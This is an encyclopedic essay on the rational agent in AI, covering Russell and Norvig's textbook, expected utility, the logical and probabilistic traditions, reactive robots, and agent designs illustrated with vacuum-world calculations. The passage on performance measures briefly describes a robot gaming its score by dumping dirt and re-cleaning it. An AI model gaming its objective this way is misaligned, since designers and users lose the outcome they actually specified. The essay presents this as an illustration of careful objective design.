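# The Rational Agent in Artificial Intelligence, from the Standard Textbook to AIXI

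## What is a rational agent?

In artificial intelligence (AI), a rational agent is a system that chooses the action with the best expected outcome, given what it has perceived and already knows. Many AI researchers describe their subject as the design of such systems. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig organised their textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (1995) around the idea, and more than 1,500 universities in 135 countries use the book, according to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026). Marcus Hutter later took the idea to a mathematical extreme with AIXI, a formula for an agent that maximises its expected reward knowing only that some computer program could generate its world. The textbook and the formula share a small vocabulary, and most later disputes are about one of its terms.

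### Agents, percepts and policies

In *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of their book, Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A person is an agent, with eyes for sensors and hands for actuators, and so is a program that receives keystrokes and writes files. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, adds corporations, nations and thermostats. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) points out that these conditions are much looser than those for human agency. The looseness is useful because it lets one theory cover both a thermostat and a taxi driver.

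A percept is what the agent receives from its environment at one moment. In the textbook's running example, a robot vacuum cleaner works in a world of two squares, A and B. Each percept consists of the robot's location and whether there is dirt there, so there are four possible percepts. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of percepts and actions. Russell and Norvig call this the agent function and define it on percepts alone. If the agent never randomises, this difference doesn't matter, because the policy and the past percepts determine the past actions.

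One can picture a policy as a table with a row for every history. The program that produces the behaviour is distinct from this table and can be far smaller. In the vacuum world, there are 4¹⁰ possible histories of ten percepts, just over a million, yet a three-line program handles them all: if the square is dirty, clean it; otherwise, if in A, go right; if in B, go left. No physical machine could store the table for a realistic environment. On this view, much of the work of AI is finding small programs that behave as a good table would.

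### Scores inside and outside the agent

A performance measure is an outside standard by which someone, usually the designer, scores an agent's behaviour. Russell and Norvig apply it to the states of the environment, because an agent that scored itself could get a perfect score by deluding itself. The designer must still choose the measure carefully. If the designer scores the vacuum robot on the amount of dirt it cleans up, the robot can maximise its score by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt back out and cleaning it up again. Russell and Norvig suggest instead awarding one point for each clean square at each time step. The fourth edition's version of *Intelligent Agents* calls the evaluation of behaviour by its consequences "consequentialism", a term from moral philosophy.

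A utility function gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. It belongs to the agent, and Russell and Norvig call it "essentially an internalization of the performance measure". Since an action can usually lead to several outcomes, the agent needs an average. The expected utility of an action *a* after a history *h* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*, *h*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P is the probability of each outcome and U is its utility. A rational agent takes the action with the highest figure. (There is also a theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, that any agent whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if it were maximising some expected utility.)

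A reward is a number that the agent receives at each step, and the agent's task is to maximize the total over time. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI that studies agents that learn behavior by trial and error, as Kaelbling, Littman and Moore explain in *Reinforcement Learning*. The agent acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy to increase its expected total reward.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats this goal as a case of maximising expected utility. Murphy defines the utility of a whole run as the sum of its rewards, so the best policy has the highest expected sum. Hutter, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, also equates utility with summed future reward. In Hutter's model the environment supplies the reward as part of the agent's input, while in Murphy's diagram the agent computes it by comparing its internal state with a goal. An agent does not need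 rewards. The three-line vacuum program receives none, and *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) notes that reinforcement learning is only one way of constructing agents.

### A decision in the vacuum world

Suppose the robot has just cleaned square A. It senses dirt only in the square it occupies, so it does not know the state of B. Cleaning a dirty square is worth 10, each action costs 1, and stopping neither costs nor earns anything. To clean B the robot has to move over and then clean, which takes two actions. If there is a 0.3 chance of dirt in B, the expected value of going is

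0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1.

That is more than the 0 from stopping, so the robot should go. If the chance of dirt is only 0.1, the sum becomes 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1, and the robot should stop. The two choices are equally good when the chance is 0.2.

Going to B is the right choice when the probability that it is dirty is 0.3, even though the trip will usually turn out badly. Seven times in ten, B is already clean, and the robot ends up 2 points worse off than if it had stayed where it was. The other three times it gains 8 points, so over a hundred such trips it can expect to come out about 100 points ahead. When the probability is 0.1, staying is the right choice, but one time in ten B stays dirty and the robot misses a net gain of 8 points.

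This calculation assumes that the robot commits to both actions before it leaves A. It can do better by checking its percept on arrival and cleaning only if it finds dirt. It then loses 1 for the move and gains 9 if B is dirty. The expected value rises to 0.3 × 9 − 1 = 1.7 when the chance of dirt is 0.3 and to −0.1 when it is 0.1, so neither decision changes. At a chance of 0.15, though, looking first does change the decision, because the committed plan is worth −0.5 and the plan that waits for the percept is worth 0.35. Russell and Norvig use the term information gathering for acting in order to improve later percepts, and they count it as an important part of rationality.

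### What rationality does not require

Rationality does not require omniscience. In Russell and Norvig's example, a pedestrian sees an old friend across the street, finds no traffic nearby and starts to cross. A cargo door then falls off a passing airliner and crushes the pedestrian. Crossing was still rational, because nothing the pedestrian had perceived or knew suggested that a door would fall. Designers could not use a standard that required the best action in hindsight, since nobody could build an agent to meet it.

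Ignorance is only a limited excuse, however. Someone who steps into a busy road without looking has no percept of the approaching truck, but the choice is still irrational because crossing blind is dangerous and looking takes little effort. It would be irrational even if the truck missed. An agent can therefore act irrationally and succeed, or act rationally and fail. In the 1995 edition, Russell and Norvig define the right action as the one that makes the agent most successful, but only "as a first approximation". Under their full definition, as given in the third edition, a rational agent chooses the action that it can expect to maximise its performance measure, given its percepts and built-in knowledge.

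A rational agent does not have to think like a person, either. Russell and Norvig allow for this in *Introduction*, the book's first chapter, where they sort definitions of AI into a two-by-two table, according to whether they concern thought or behaviour and whether they measure success by likeness to people or against an ideal.

| | Likeness to people | An ideal standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Thought** | Thinking humanly: model how people reason | Thinking rationally: draw correct inferences |
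| **Behaviour** | Acting humanly: pass for a person | Acting rationally: choose the action with the best expected outcome |

The classic example of acting humanly is the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A computer passes if an interrogator who asks it written questions cannot tell whether a person wrote the answers. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon worked on thinking humanly. They wanted their General Problem Solver, a program they described in a 1961 paper, to reason as people do as well as solve problems correctly, so they compared its reasoning steps with those of human subjects. Thinking rationally is the tradition of logic, from Aristotle's syllogisms to programs that could in principle solve any solvable problem written in logical notation. This approach ran into trouble because uncertain knowledge is hard to write as logical statements and because a problem that can be solved in principle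 may not be solvable in practice.

Russell and Norvig give two reasons for preferring to define AI as acting rationally. This definition is more general than the logical approach, because correct inference is only one of several ways to reach a good action. For example, pulling a hand off a hot stove works better as a reflex than as a reasoned decision. They also think the definition is better suited to scientific development than an approach modelled on people. The standard of rationality is mathematically well defined and applies everywhere, and researchers can use it to derive designs that provably meet it. Human behaviour, by contrast, suits one particular environment and is defined by everything people do. They compare this to flight, which succeeded after engineers stopped imitating birds and took up aerodynamics.

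These are good reasons, but the appeal to mathematics is slightly overstated. The standard is well defined only once somebody has supplied a performance measure, and Russell and Norvig concede that perfect rationality takes too much computing to be feasible in complicated environments. The choice between rationality and likeness to people is also still unsettled. In remarks that Hindustan Times published in November 2026, Russell said the field pursued rational behaviour from the late 1950s until about 2020, when it "started just imitating human beings".

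### Describing, judging and building

Researchers use the idea of a rational agent to describe, judge and build systems, and an argument about one of these uses may not apply to the others.

Almost anything can be described as an agent. Russell and Norvig note that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" on receiving "2 + 2 =", though this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They regard the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. David Poole and Alan Mackworth similarly say in *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of their AI textbook, that treating something as having goals is a modelling assumption. It is useful to model a dog that way for some purposes but not for others.

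*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether a system counts as an agent always depends on prior choices, such as where to draw the system's boundary and which goals count as meaningful. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees", and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. Similarly, a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because every policy earns the maximum reward. Observed behaviour alone therefore cannot establish what a system's goal is, or whether it has one. The paper's argument is philosophical, and it leaves a formal proof to later work.

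Even so, some descriptions are better than others, and *Agents and Devices* (2018) offers a way to compare them. Given a record of a system's inputs and actions, the method finds the goal that best explains the actions, assuming the system mostly pursues that goal well, and the mechanical input-output rule that fits best. It then compares how probable the record is under each explanation. The result is a subjective probability that the system is an agent rather than a device.

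As a standard, rationality applies to an agent's behaviour, not to the mechanism that produces it. Russell and Norvig's three-line vacuum program contains no utility function and calculates no expectations, but it is rational if the measure awards one point per clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, the robot knows the layout and clean squares stay clean. Under those conditions, no other program has a higher expected score. If each move loses a point, the same program is irrational, because it keeps moving between the two squares after both are clean. Whether a program is rational therefore depends on the performance measure, its prior knowledge, its available actions and what it has perceived.

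A designer who uses the idea as a recipe gives the machine a model of its environment and an explicit utility function, and the machine searches for the action with the highest expected utility. Russell calls the general approach the standard model and sums it up as "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest". The approach is attractive because it is flexible. To send an automated taxi somewhere new, the designer changes the destination, whereas a taxi that followed fixed rules for when to turn would need new rules. A utility function can also settle trade-offs, such as speed against safety, that a goal alone leaves open.

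An agent that maximizes its expected utility can still do badly on the designer's performance measure. Suppose the designer of the two-square robot gives it a utility of 10 for cleaning a dirty square but forgets to include the penalty for moving. If the other square has a 0.1 chance of being dirty, the robot calculates an expected utility of 1 and moves there. This is the best choice under its own utility function, but each such move loses an average of one point on the designer's performance measure.

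## How did AI come to be defined as the study of rational agents?

Economists and statisticians had a mathematical theory of rational choice before AI had a name. But for about the first thirty years of AI, most researchers in the field used a simpler principle from logic, that an agent should take an action if it knows the action will achieve its goal. The definition of AI as the study of rational agents developed in the 1980s, when some researchers brought probability and utility back into the field and others began to describe programs only by what they perceive and do.

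### A theory of choice

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, thought of utility as the pleasure an action produces minus the pain. Doyle (1992) recounts in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* that this failed as psychology because anyone who explained everyday behaviour this way had to assume "some rather exotic pleasures and pains". Economists kept the utility function but stopped using it to measure feelings. In the modern version, which Doyle traces to Vilfredo Pareto, the function only records preferences, so if an agent prefers B to A, B gets the higher number.

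Ranking outcomes is little help when an action might lead to several of them, because averaging ranks is meaningless. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey got around this in an essay published in 1931 by showing how to measure a person's utilities and degrees of belief together, using only the person's choices.

Suppose someone prefers outcome A to outcome B, and doesn't care for its own sake how a certain coin lands. Offer two gambles: A on heads and B on tails, or B on heads and A on tails. If the person is indifferent between them, they must think heads and tails equally likely. The coin can now serve as a measuring instrument. Give A a utility of 100 and B a utility of 0. If the person would just as soon have outcome C for certain as toss the coin for A or B, then C has a utility of 50. An outcome D halfway between C and A has a utility of 75, and so on. With this scale one can measure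 any other belief. If the person is indifferent between D for certain and a gamble that pays A if it rains and B if it doesn't, then

P(rain) = (U(D) − U(B)) / (U(A) − U(B)) = 75/100 = 0.75,

provided that rain does not itself change how much A and B are worth to them. The choice of 0 and 100 is arbitrary, as with a temperature scale. Any other zero and unit would give the same choices and the same probability.

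John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published their own theorem on expected utility in 1944, taking the probabilities as known. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from conditions on preferences. Most AI researchers who use decision theory use Savage's version.

Economists used perfectly rational agents as an idealised model to prove theorems about markets in equilibrium. Researchers in operations research, the mathematical study of how organisations should schedule work and share out resources, were more interested in giving advice. So were decision analysts, who from the 1960s applied the theory to real decisions in business, government and medicine. Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, stress that these analysts never offered it as a description of how people behave. Psychologists had found consistent biases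 in human judgement, which the analysts saw as a reason people need help. A theory of how one ought to choose was also a natural specification for a machine.

### Rationality as logic

Von Neumann helped develop both the computer and decision theory, and a few early AI programs used decision theory. Most researchers in the field, however, preferred symbols to numbers. In 1958 John McCarthy proposed a program called the advice taker, which would store what it knew as sentences in a formal language and draw conclusions from them. Some of these conclusions would be instructions, which the program would carry out. In McCarthy's example, someone sits at a desk at home and wants to be at the airport. From sentences about where the desk, the car and the airport are, and about walking and driving, the program deduces the instruction to walk to the car.

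Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, identify this as the practical syllogism of philosophy, under which an agent should take any action that it believes is guaranteed to achieve one of its goals. They write that this was AI's theoretical foundation, if it had one. McCarthy wanted to establish what a program could do in principle before worrying about what it could do in practice. Russell and Subramanian think that was probably right at such an early stage, but they doubt that the field would have started this way if it had known how many problems are intractable.

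Allen Newell gave the logical idea its most careful statement in the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Engineers already described computers at several levels, from electrical devices through logic circuits to the symbols that a program manipulates. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) proposed one more level above the symbols. At this level, the system is an agent with a body, some knowledge and some goals. Its behaviour follows a single law, which Newell called the principle of rationality: if the agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action.

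To predict such an agent, an observer needs to know what it knows, what it wants and what it can physically do, but not how it stores its knowledge. People already predict each other this way, which is why they are puzzled when a friend who knows the way to a restaurant doesn't turn up. Newell insisted that the knowledge level really exists, and offered this as a scientific hypothesis that could be wrong. Russell and Norvig later made a weaker claim, treating the agent as a tool for analysing systems.

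The principle doesn't define a best action. If a bus and a taxi would both reach the airport on time, the agent selects both. Newell therefore added further rules. If the agent also has the goal of spending less than $20, and only the bus and walking meet it, the agent selects only actions that meet both goals, in this case the bus. But if only the taxi is fast enough and only the bus is cheap enough, no action meets both goals and the rules give no answer. They also fail if the taxi might get stuck in traffic, since then the agent doesn't know that any action leads to its goal.

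Decision theory seems suited to these cases, and Newell knew it well. He accepted preferences and expected values as extensions of the principle but denied that they would ever yield a rule that settles every choice. In his view, a complete utility function appears to settle every choice only because it attributes to the agent preferences that already dictate them all, so knowledge no longer connects actions to goals. "Such a move actually abandons the enterprise", he wrote. This is a good objection to inferring a utility function from an agent's behaviour and then using it to explain that behaviour. It is weaker when a designer fixes the utilities beforehand. For example, a travel program given the costs of a missed flight and a taxi fare must still use its knowledge of the traffic to decide which to risk.

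Logic also had practical problems. In 1965 Alan Robinson devised resolution, a uniform proof method suited to computers, and many researchers hoped it would serve as a general reasoning engine. Within about five years, by Newell's account, it was clear that resolution could not prove theorems that people find hard or plan a robot's actions. Doyle saw a more basic problem, which was that logic determines which inferences are sound but not which are worth making. A reasoner guided only by logic is left with the rule "If it's sound, do it!" From "the car is at home", a program can soundly infer "the car is at home or the moon is made of cheese", and it can keep making such inferences forever without working out how to get to the airport.

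### The return of probability

The earliest programs for medical diagnosis, from 1959 on, used probability. Researchers gave it up largely because it seemed to need too many numbers and too much computing. Suppose a doctor considers twenty diseases and ten symptoms, each either present or absent. Since a patient can have several diseases at once, a full table of probabilities needs an entry for each of the 2³⁰ combinations. That is more than a billion numbers, far more than any expert could supply. AI researchers also doubted that probabilities could express the rich structure of what an expert knows.

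Belief networks answered both complaints. A belief network is a diagram in which each variable has arrows coming from the variables that directly influence it, and it rests on the idea of conditional independence. Two things are conditionally independent if, given what one already knows, learning about one of them does not change the probability of the other. Once a doctor knows that a patient has flu, for example, hearing a cough may leave the chance of fever where it was. If each of the thirty variables depends directly on at most three others, the expert has to supply no more than 30 × 2³ = 240 probabilities. The arrows themselves record the structure that the critics thought probability could not capture. (Computing an answer from a large network can still take very long.)

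An influence diagram adds decisions and utilities to the network, so that a program can recommend an action as well as a diagnosis. The best action may not be to treat the most likely illness. If a patient probably has a harmless virus but has a one-in-ten chance of a deadly, treatable infection, it may be better to treat the infection.

While working on Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases, David Heckerman, Eric Horvitz and Bharat Nathwani saw the limits of early probabilistic methods and tried other ways of handling uncertainty. They returned to probability and decision theory after theoretical and experimental results supported them. *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence*, by Horvitz, Breese and Henrion, surveyed work of this kind in 1988. Russell and Norvig credit Horvitz's group with proposing maximising expected utility as a basis for AI.

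Judea Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* came out in the same year. Probability was then still controversial in AI, according to Maize's *When Artificial Intelligence embraced uncertainty*, and Pearl's book made him one of the most cited people in computer science within a few years. But probability had not replaced logic by the end of the decade. In 1991 Henrion and colleagues reported that many AI researchers still thought decision theory intractable and inexpressive, and in 1992 Doyle was still arguing that the economic idea of rationality deserved as large a role in the field as the logical one.

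### Where the definition came from

Russell and Subramanian attribute the definition of AI as "the computational study of rational behaviour" to a 1983 paper by Doyle. Russell and Norvig also credit Doyle with proposing that the design of rational agents is the core of AI and would remain so as other topics split off into new disciplines.

In *What is Rational Psychology?*, Doyle (1983) instead calls for a branch of mathematics that would classify all possible minds, including vending machines. "Rational" refers to the method, reasoning rather than experiment, and Doyle warns that rational psychology "is not the study of rational agents". The prediction about topics splitting off better fits a later editorial, *Big Problems for Artificial Intelligence*, in which Doyle (1988) expects neighbouring fields to take back most of AI's problems, leaving among other things an engineering discipline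 that builds "agents with specified capacities or behaviors". Those agents need not be rational, and rationality is only one of the big problems the editorial lists.

Doyle later gave rationality a central place. Doyle (1988), in *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government*, finds it "curious" that a field that aims to build agents with limited powers of reasoning made so little explicit use of the idea. But the one-line definition seems to come more from the people who cited the 1983 paper than from the paper itself.

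The other half of the definition, the agent that maps percepts to actions, has a separate history. Russell and Norvig trace it to economics and to behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner, who tried to reduce psychology to links between stimulus and response. Later philosophers, partly under the influence of the computer, put internal states back between the two. By 1987 Michael Genesereth and Nils Nilsson had both versions in their textbook *Logical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*. Its last chapter, whose contents ProofWiki's *Logical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* lists, starts with "tropistic" agents and goes on to "hysteretic" and "knowledge-level" ones. The action of a tropistic agent depends only on its present percept:

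action = *f*(percept).

A hysteretic agent also has an internal state, which each percept updates:

action = *f*(state, percept), new state = *g*(state, percept).

Since the state can summarize everything the agent has perceived, the second kind covers policies that depend on the whole history. Russell and Subramanian called this treatment "fairly standard" when they used it. They added a performance measure, which completed the definition of a rational agent.

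This definition appealed partly because anyone can check behaviour. *Rethinking rationality*, a discussion of the term in psychology, makes the general point that a definition in terms of careful thought is hard to apply because nobody can observe thoughts, whereas axioms give a standard to compare behaviour with. The definition also appealed for reasons specific to AI. Doyle complained in 1983 that the field's vocabulary was "about as precise as that of poetry", and companies had begun to rely on AI programs from about 1980. Engineers need specifications, and the decision theorists, statisticians and operations researchers entering the field already had some.

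Military funding was present throughout. Newell's address and Doyle's 1983 paper both acknowledge support from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, under the same order number. This support does little to explain why expected utility won, because the agency also funded Newell, who doubted utility theory.

### Robots without plans

While some researchers were replacing logic with probability, others objected to the assumption in both approaches that an agent represents the world, considers its options and then acts. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had criticized this view since 1965. He argued that skilled people mostly respond to what a situation calls for without consulting facts or rules. A program that works from stored facts needs a rule to pick out the relevant ones, then another rule for when to apply the first, and so on without end.

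Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox, filmed people trying to use a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system contained a plan of the copying job and interpreted whatever users did as a step in it. When users misunderstood the instructions, the machine often could not detect this, because its sensors registered little more than button presses and the movement of paper. Suchman concluded in 1987 that plans do not control what people do. A canoeist may plan a route through rapids, but once in the water relies on skill and responds to the current. The plan helps the canoeist get into a good position to use that skill.

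Philip Agre and David Chapman built a similar program, Pengi, in the same year. It played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees chasing it. A fixed network of simple rules determined each move from what was currently on the screen. Pengi kept no map of the maze and no list of bees. It used descriptions such as "the bee I am chasing", which referred to different bees at different moments.

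Rodney Brooks, at MIT, built physical robots that acted without plans. The first, Allen, had a ring of sonar sensors and three layers of control that all ran continuously.

- The bottom layer kept Allen from hitting things. It treated every object that the sonar detected as a force pushing the robot away, added up the forces and moved the robot in the resulting direction. If something was directly ahead, the robot halted.
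- The middle layer made Allen wander, by choosing a new random heading every ten seconds or so. The robot combined this heading with the push from the obstacles.
- The top layer looked for distant open space and set a heading towards it, which overrode the random one.

Suppose Allen is heading for the far end of a corridor and a person steps in front of it. A planning robot would add the person to its map, work out a new route and follow it. Allen has no representation of a person and never computes a path. Its sonar readings on that side get shorter, so the push away from the person grows and the robot swerves. Once the person is behind it, the push fades, and the top layer, which tracks the robot's progress from its wheel rotations, corrects the heading.

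### Did the definition answer the critics?

Russell and Subramanian responded with a definition of an agent that includes these systems. They write that what matters first about an agent is "what it does, not necessarily what it thinks", and they name Brooks and Agre and Chapman among those whose work the definition accommodates. Russell and Norvig likewise include reflex agents, which respond immediately to percepts, among their basic designs. The definition of an agent does not mention plans, so Allen qualifies. Builders of agents also adopted Brooks's engineering. In *References and Further Reading*, David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook cites Brooks's layered design as one of two sources for its account of hierarchical control.

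Doyle supplied the argument behind this move. An agent can choose rationally without calculating anything, as the three-line vacuum program does. A traveller who copies a better-informed companion can also be perfectly rational. Doyle calls such choices implicitly rational, and notes that AI designers usually prefer them because they should take less computing. However, a fixed rule is rational only where it happens to give the best action. For example, a reactive robot that steers by adding up pushes and pulls can get stuck in a dead end, at a point where the pull of its destination and the push of the walls cancel out. If a robot with a map would have got out, the reactive one is the worse agent by this standard.

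The definition mostly succeeds as a reply to Brooks. His main claim was that robots can act well without central plans and models, and the definition allows for that. But it doesn't help anyone decide whether to build the next robot with a map, because it implies only that the better-performing robot is better.

Agre and Chapman's point is harder to accommodate. Russell and Subramanian's formal account begins with sets of possible percepts and actions given in advance. In Pengi, the possible percepts depend on what the program is doing, since there is no "bee I am chasing" until the chase begins. A function from screen images to moves could still match everything Pengi does, but it would leave out what Agre and Chapman thought explained the behaviour.

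The definition does little to address the objections of Dreyfus and Suchman. Calling behaviour rational requires a performance measure that is fixed before the agent acts. Suchman gave evidence that people often work out their goals, and what would count as achieving them, while they are acting. An observer can always choose a measure afterwards and score the canoeist by it, but then the measure comes from the observer, and where it comes from was the point in dispute.

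## How did the leading textbook use the agent idea, and did it unify the field?

The rational agent gave AI a definition, but students who took up the subject in the early 1990s still found a set of barely related topics. Nils Nilsson, co-author of *Logical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, compared the field to Los Angeles, which people mocked as a dozen suburbs without a city, and called it "twelve topics in search of a subject". Kumar (1998) recalls the joke in *Nilsson's New Synthesis* and lists the topics that an instructor had to combine into a one-semester course: search, representation, reasoning, vision, planning, learning, uncertainty, natural language, robotics, game playing, expert systems, and the programming languages Lisp and Prolog.

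Russell and Norvig tried to unify the field by treating every topic as a contribution to a single agent that perceives and acts. In the preface to the second edition of their textbook, they explain that they wanted to put the field's knowledge into a common framework instead of presenting each subfield in its own historical context, and they apologise to researchers whose subfields became harder to recognise.

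The publisher's blurb for the first edition of Russell and Norvig is a little unfair to its predecessors in claiming that no earlier AI text had presented a unified picture of the field. According to a history column in Communications of the ACM, earlier textbooks had already replaced anthologies and tried to draw out principles and theories. Genesereth and Nilsson had even included agents, but in their last chapter, after the logic. Russell and Norvig put agents in their second chapter, before any technique, so that readers could ask what each technique would do for an agent.

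### Describing the task first

Russell and Norvig tell designers to begin by describing the task environment, which consists of the performance measure, environment, actuators and sensors, or PEAS for short. Their main example is an automated taxi. Its performance measure rewards trips that are safe, fast, legal and comfortable. Its environment contains roads, other traffic, pedestrians and passengers. The taxi acts through the steering, accelerator, brakes and horn, and it perceives through cameras, a speedometer and satellite positioning.

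The same four headings work for a program without a body. A medical diagnosis system acts by displaying questions, tests and treatments on a screen, and it perceives whatever the staff type in. Its performance measure might combine the patient's health with the cost of care. Writing down all four parts early is useful because they affect each other. If the designer leaves cost out of the performance measure, the program that scores best may order every test the hospital offers.

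Russell and Norvig then classify environments by a handful of properties. A crossword puzzle and a taxi ride are near opposites.

| Question about the environment | Crossword | Taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Do the sensors show everything that matters to the choice? (fully or partially observable) | Yes | No |
| Are there other agents to take into account? (single-agent or multiagent) | No | Yes |
| Do the present state and the action settle what happens next? (deterministic or not) | Yes | No |
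| Do present choices affect later ones? (sequential or episodic) | Yes | Yes |
| Can the world change while the agent is thinking? (dynamic or static) | No | Yes |
| Do time, states and actions come in separate steps? (discrete or continuous) | Yes | No |

Later editions also classify environments by whether the agent knows their rules. Knowing the rules is different from seeing the whole state. Someone playing solitaire knows the rules but can't see the face-down cards, while someone trying a new video game may see the entire screen but not know what the buttons do.

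These distinctions matter because many AI techniques work only in environments with certain properties. A technique for solving crosswords can take as long as it likes and never has to check whether the grid has changed. An automated taxi that relied on the same technique would crash, because traffic keeps moving while the taxi computes what to do.

### From reflexes to learning

Russell and Norvig describe four basic agent designs and a way of adding learning to any of them. The simplest, the simple reflex agent, chooses its action from the current percept alone, using rules such as "if the car in front is braking, brake". The three-line vacuum program is a simple reflex agent. It works because each percept contains all the information the program needs.

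Suppose the robot loses its location sensor and can tell only whether its square is dirty. When the square is clean, the robot has to move without knowing which square it is in. If it always goes left, a robot in A will push against the wall forever while B stays dirty. If it instead tosses a coin to choose between left and right, it will reach the other square after two tosses on average.

A model-based reflex agent does better by keeping track of what it can't currently perceive. Like Genesereth and Nilsson's hysteretic agent, it has an internal state, which it updates using knowledge of how the world changes and how the state of the world shows up in percepts. After going right, the robot can remember that it must be in B. If dirt never returns, the robot can also stop once it remembers cleaning both squares, which the three-line program cannot do.

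To decide which way to turn at a junction, a taxi needs a destination as well as knowledge of the state of the world. A goal-based agent uses its model to predict the result of each action and picks one that leads to the goal. When several routes reach the destination, or none is sure to, a utility-based agent can weigh time, cost and risk by comparing expected utilities.

Any of these designs can become a learning agent. The part that selects actions, which is the whole agent in the simpler designs, becomes what Russell and Norvig call the performance element. Three more parts surround it:

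- The critic compares what happens with a fixed standard and reports how well the agent is doing.
- The learning element uses this feedback to change the performance element.
- The problem generator suggests actions that may be poor in the short run but could teach the agent something.

In the taxi example, the performance element swings left across three lanes of traffic, and the critic detects other drivers swearing. The learning element then adds a rule against that manoeuvre. The problem generator might suggest testing the brakes on different road surfaces. The critic's standard, like the performance measure, has to lie outside the agent.

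In the prefaces to the second and third editions, Russell and Norvig argue that the need to learn favours agents with explicit knowledge. A taxi that represents how well its brakes work can revise that one fact when it starts to rain, and all its later decisions will reflect the change. A reflex agent would have to rewrite many separate rules. The argument is sensible, but the most successful learning systems of the following years were neural networks, which store what they learn as millions or billions of numerical weights rather than as explicit facts.

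### Search, planning, belief networks and vision

A search algorithm finds a path through a graph, such as the shortest route between two towns on a map. In the textbook, a "problem-solving agent" uses search to decide what to do. The agent adopts a goal, describes its situation as states and actions, searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and then carries out the sequence. The graph is the agent's model of the world, and the performance measure supplies the cost of each step.

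Whether this works depends on the listed properties of the environment. If the environment is deterministic and known, and the agent knows where it starts, it can plan the whole sequence and carry it out without observing anything further. If an action may have several results, the agent needs a plan with branches, such as "if the bridge is closed, go back to the main road". If the agent can't observe everything, it can search over belief states, which the third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook defines as sets of possible worlds. That edition also added more on these cases.

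The vacuum world shows how far an agent can get this way. Suppose the robot has no sensors at all. It could be in either square, and each square could be clean or dirty, so there are eight possible states. The plan "go right, clean, go left, clean" narrows them down:

1. After going right, the robot must be in B. Four possibilities remain, one for each combination of clean and dirty squares.
2. After cleaning, B must be clean, which leaves two possibilities.
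3. After going left, the robot is in A, and there are still two possibilities.
4. After cleaning again, only one state is possible, with both squares clean.

The robot has finished the job without perceiving anything. An ordinary graph search algorithm can find this plan if each node stands for a belief state instead of a single state. Here the agent framework adds to the algorithm by specifying what the nodes should represent.

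Planning does the same job as search but describes states in more detail. Ordinary search treats each state as a single unit with no internal structure, which Russell and Norvig call an atomic representation. In a factored representation, a state is a list of attributes with values, and in a structured one, it consists of objects and the relations between them. A vacuum robot in a building with 30 rooms can be in any of them, and there are 2³⁰ combinations of clean and dirty rooms, which makes about 32 billion states. A planner can cover all the cleaning actions with one rule: if the robot is in a room, cleaning makes that room clean and changes nothing else.

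A researcher who works only on planning can stop once the program has produced a correct plan, but an agent also has to carry it out. If someone walks mud into the fourth room after the robot has left, the robot must notice that its percepts differ from what the plan predicted, and plan again. The agent framework thus adds work that planning research could leave out. It contributed less to the planning algorithms themselves. Russell and Norvig report that the methods in their first edition could produce plans of only dozens of steps, while those in the second could produce plans of tens of thousands. This improvement came from better algorithms, which would have been just as fast without the agent framework.

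Belief networks (the textbook calls them Bayesian networks) give the agent probabilities when its percepts don't settle the state of the world. Suppose the vacuum robot's dirt sensor is unreliable. There is a 0.3 chance that the square is dirty. The sensor signals dirt 90% of the time when the square is dirty, and 20% of the time when it is clean. After a signal, the probability of dirt is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66.

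Without a signal, the probability of dirt is 0.03 / 0.59, or about 0.05. A network of two variables, with an arrow from dirt to signal, represents this calculation, and a larger network does the same for many variables.

Whether the robot should clean depends on the value of the results as well as the 0.66 chance of dirt. As before, cleaning a dirty square is worth 10 and each attempt subtracts 1, so the robot should clean when the chance of dirt is above 0.1. It should therefore clean after a signal and otherwise leave the square alone, for an expected value of 0.27 × 10 − 0.41 = 2.29. With no sensor, its best choice is to clean every time, for an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. The sensor thus adds 0.29 per use, and the robot should not give up more than that for a reading. This number depends on what the agent can do and what the results are worth to it, as well as on probabilities,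 so it is a good example of what the textbook gains by keeping these subjects together.

Vision is the hardest case of the four because researchers can define the problem without mentioning agents, as recovering the objects in a scene and their positions from an image. Russell and Norvig instead treat vision as something an agent does to achieve its goals. On this view, what the agent should extract from an image depends on the decision it has to make. A taxi approaching another car, for example, needs to know when to brake. If the image of the car ahead widens by 5% a second and both speeds stay the same, the taxi will reach it in about 20 seconds. The taxi can work this out without knowing the car's make, size or distance.

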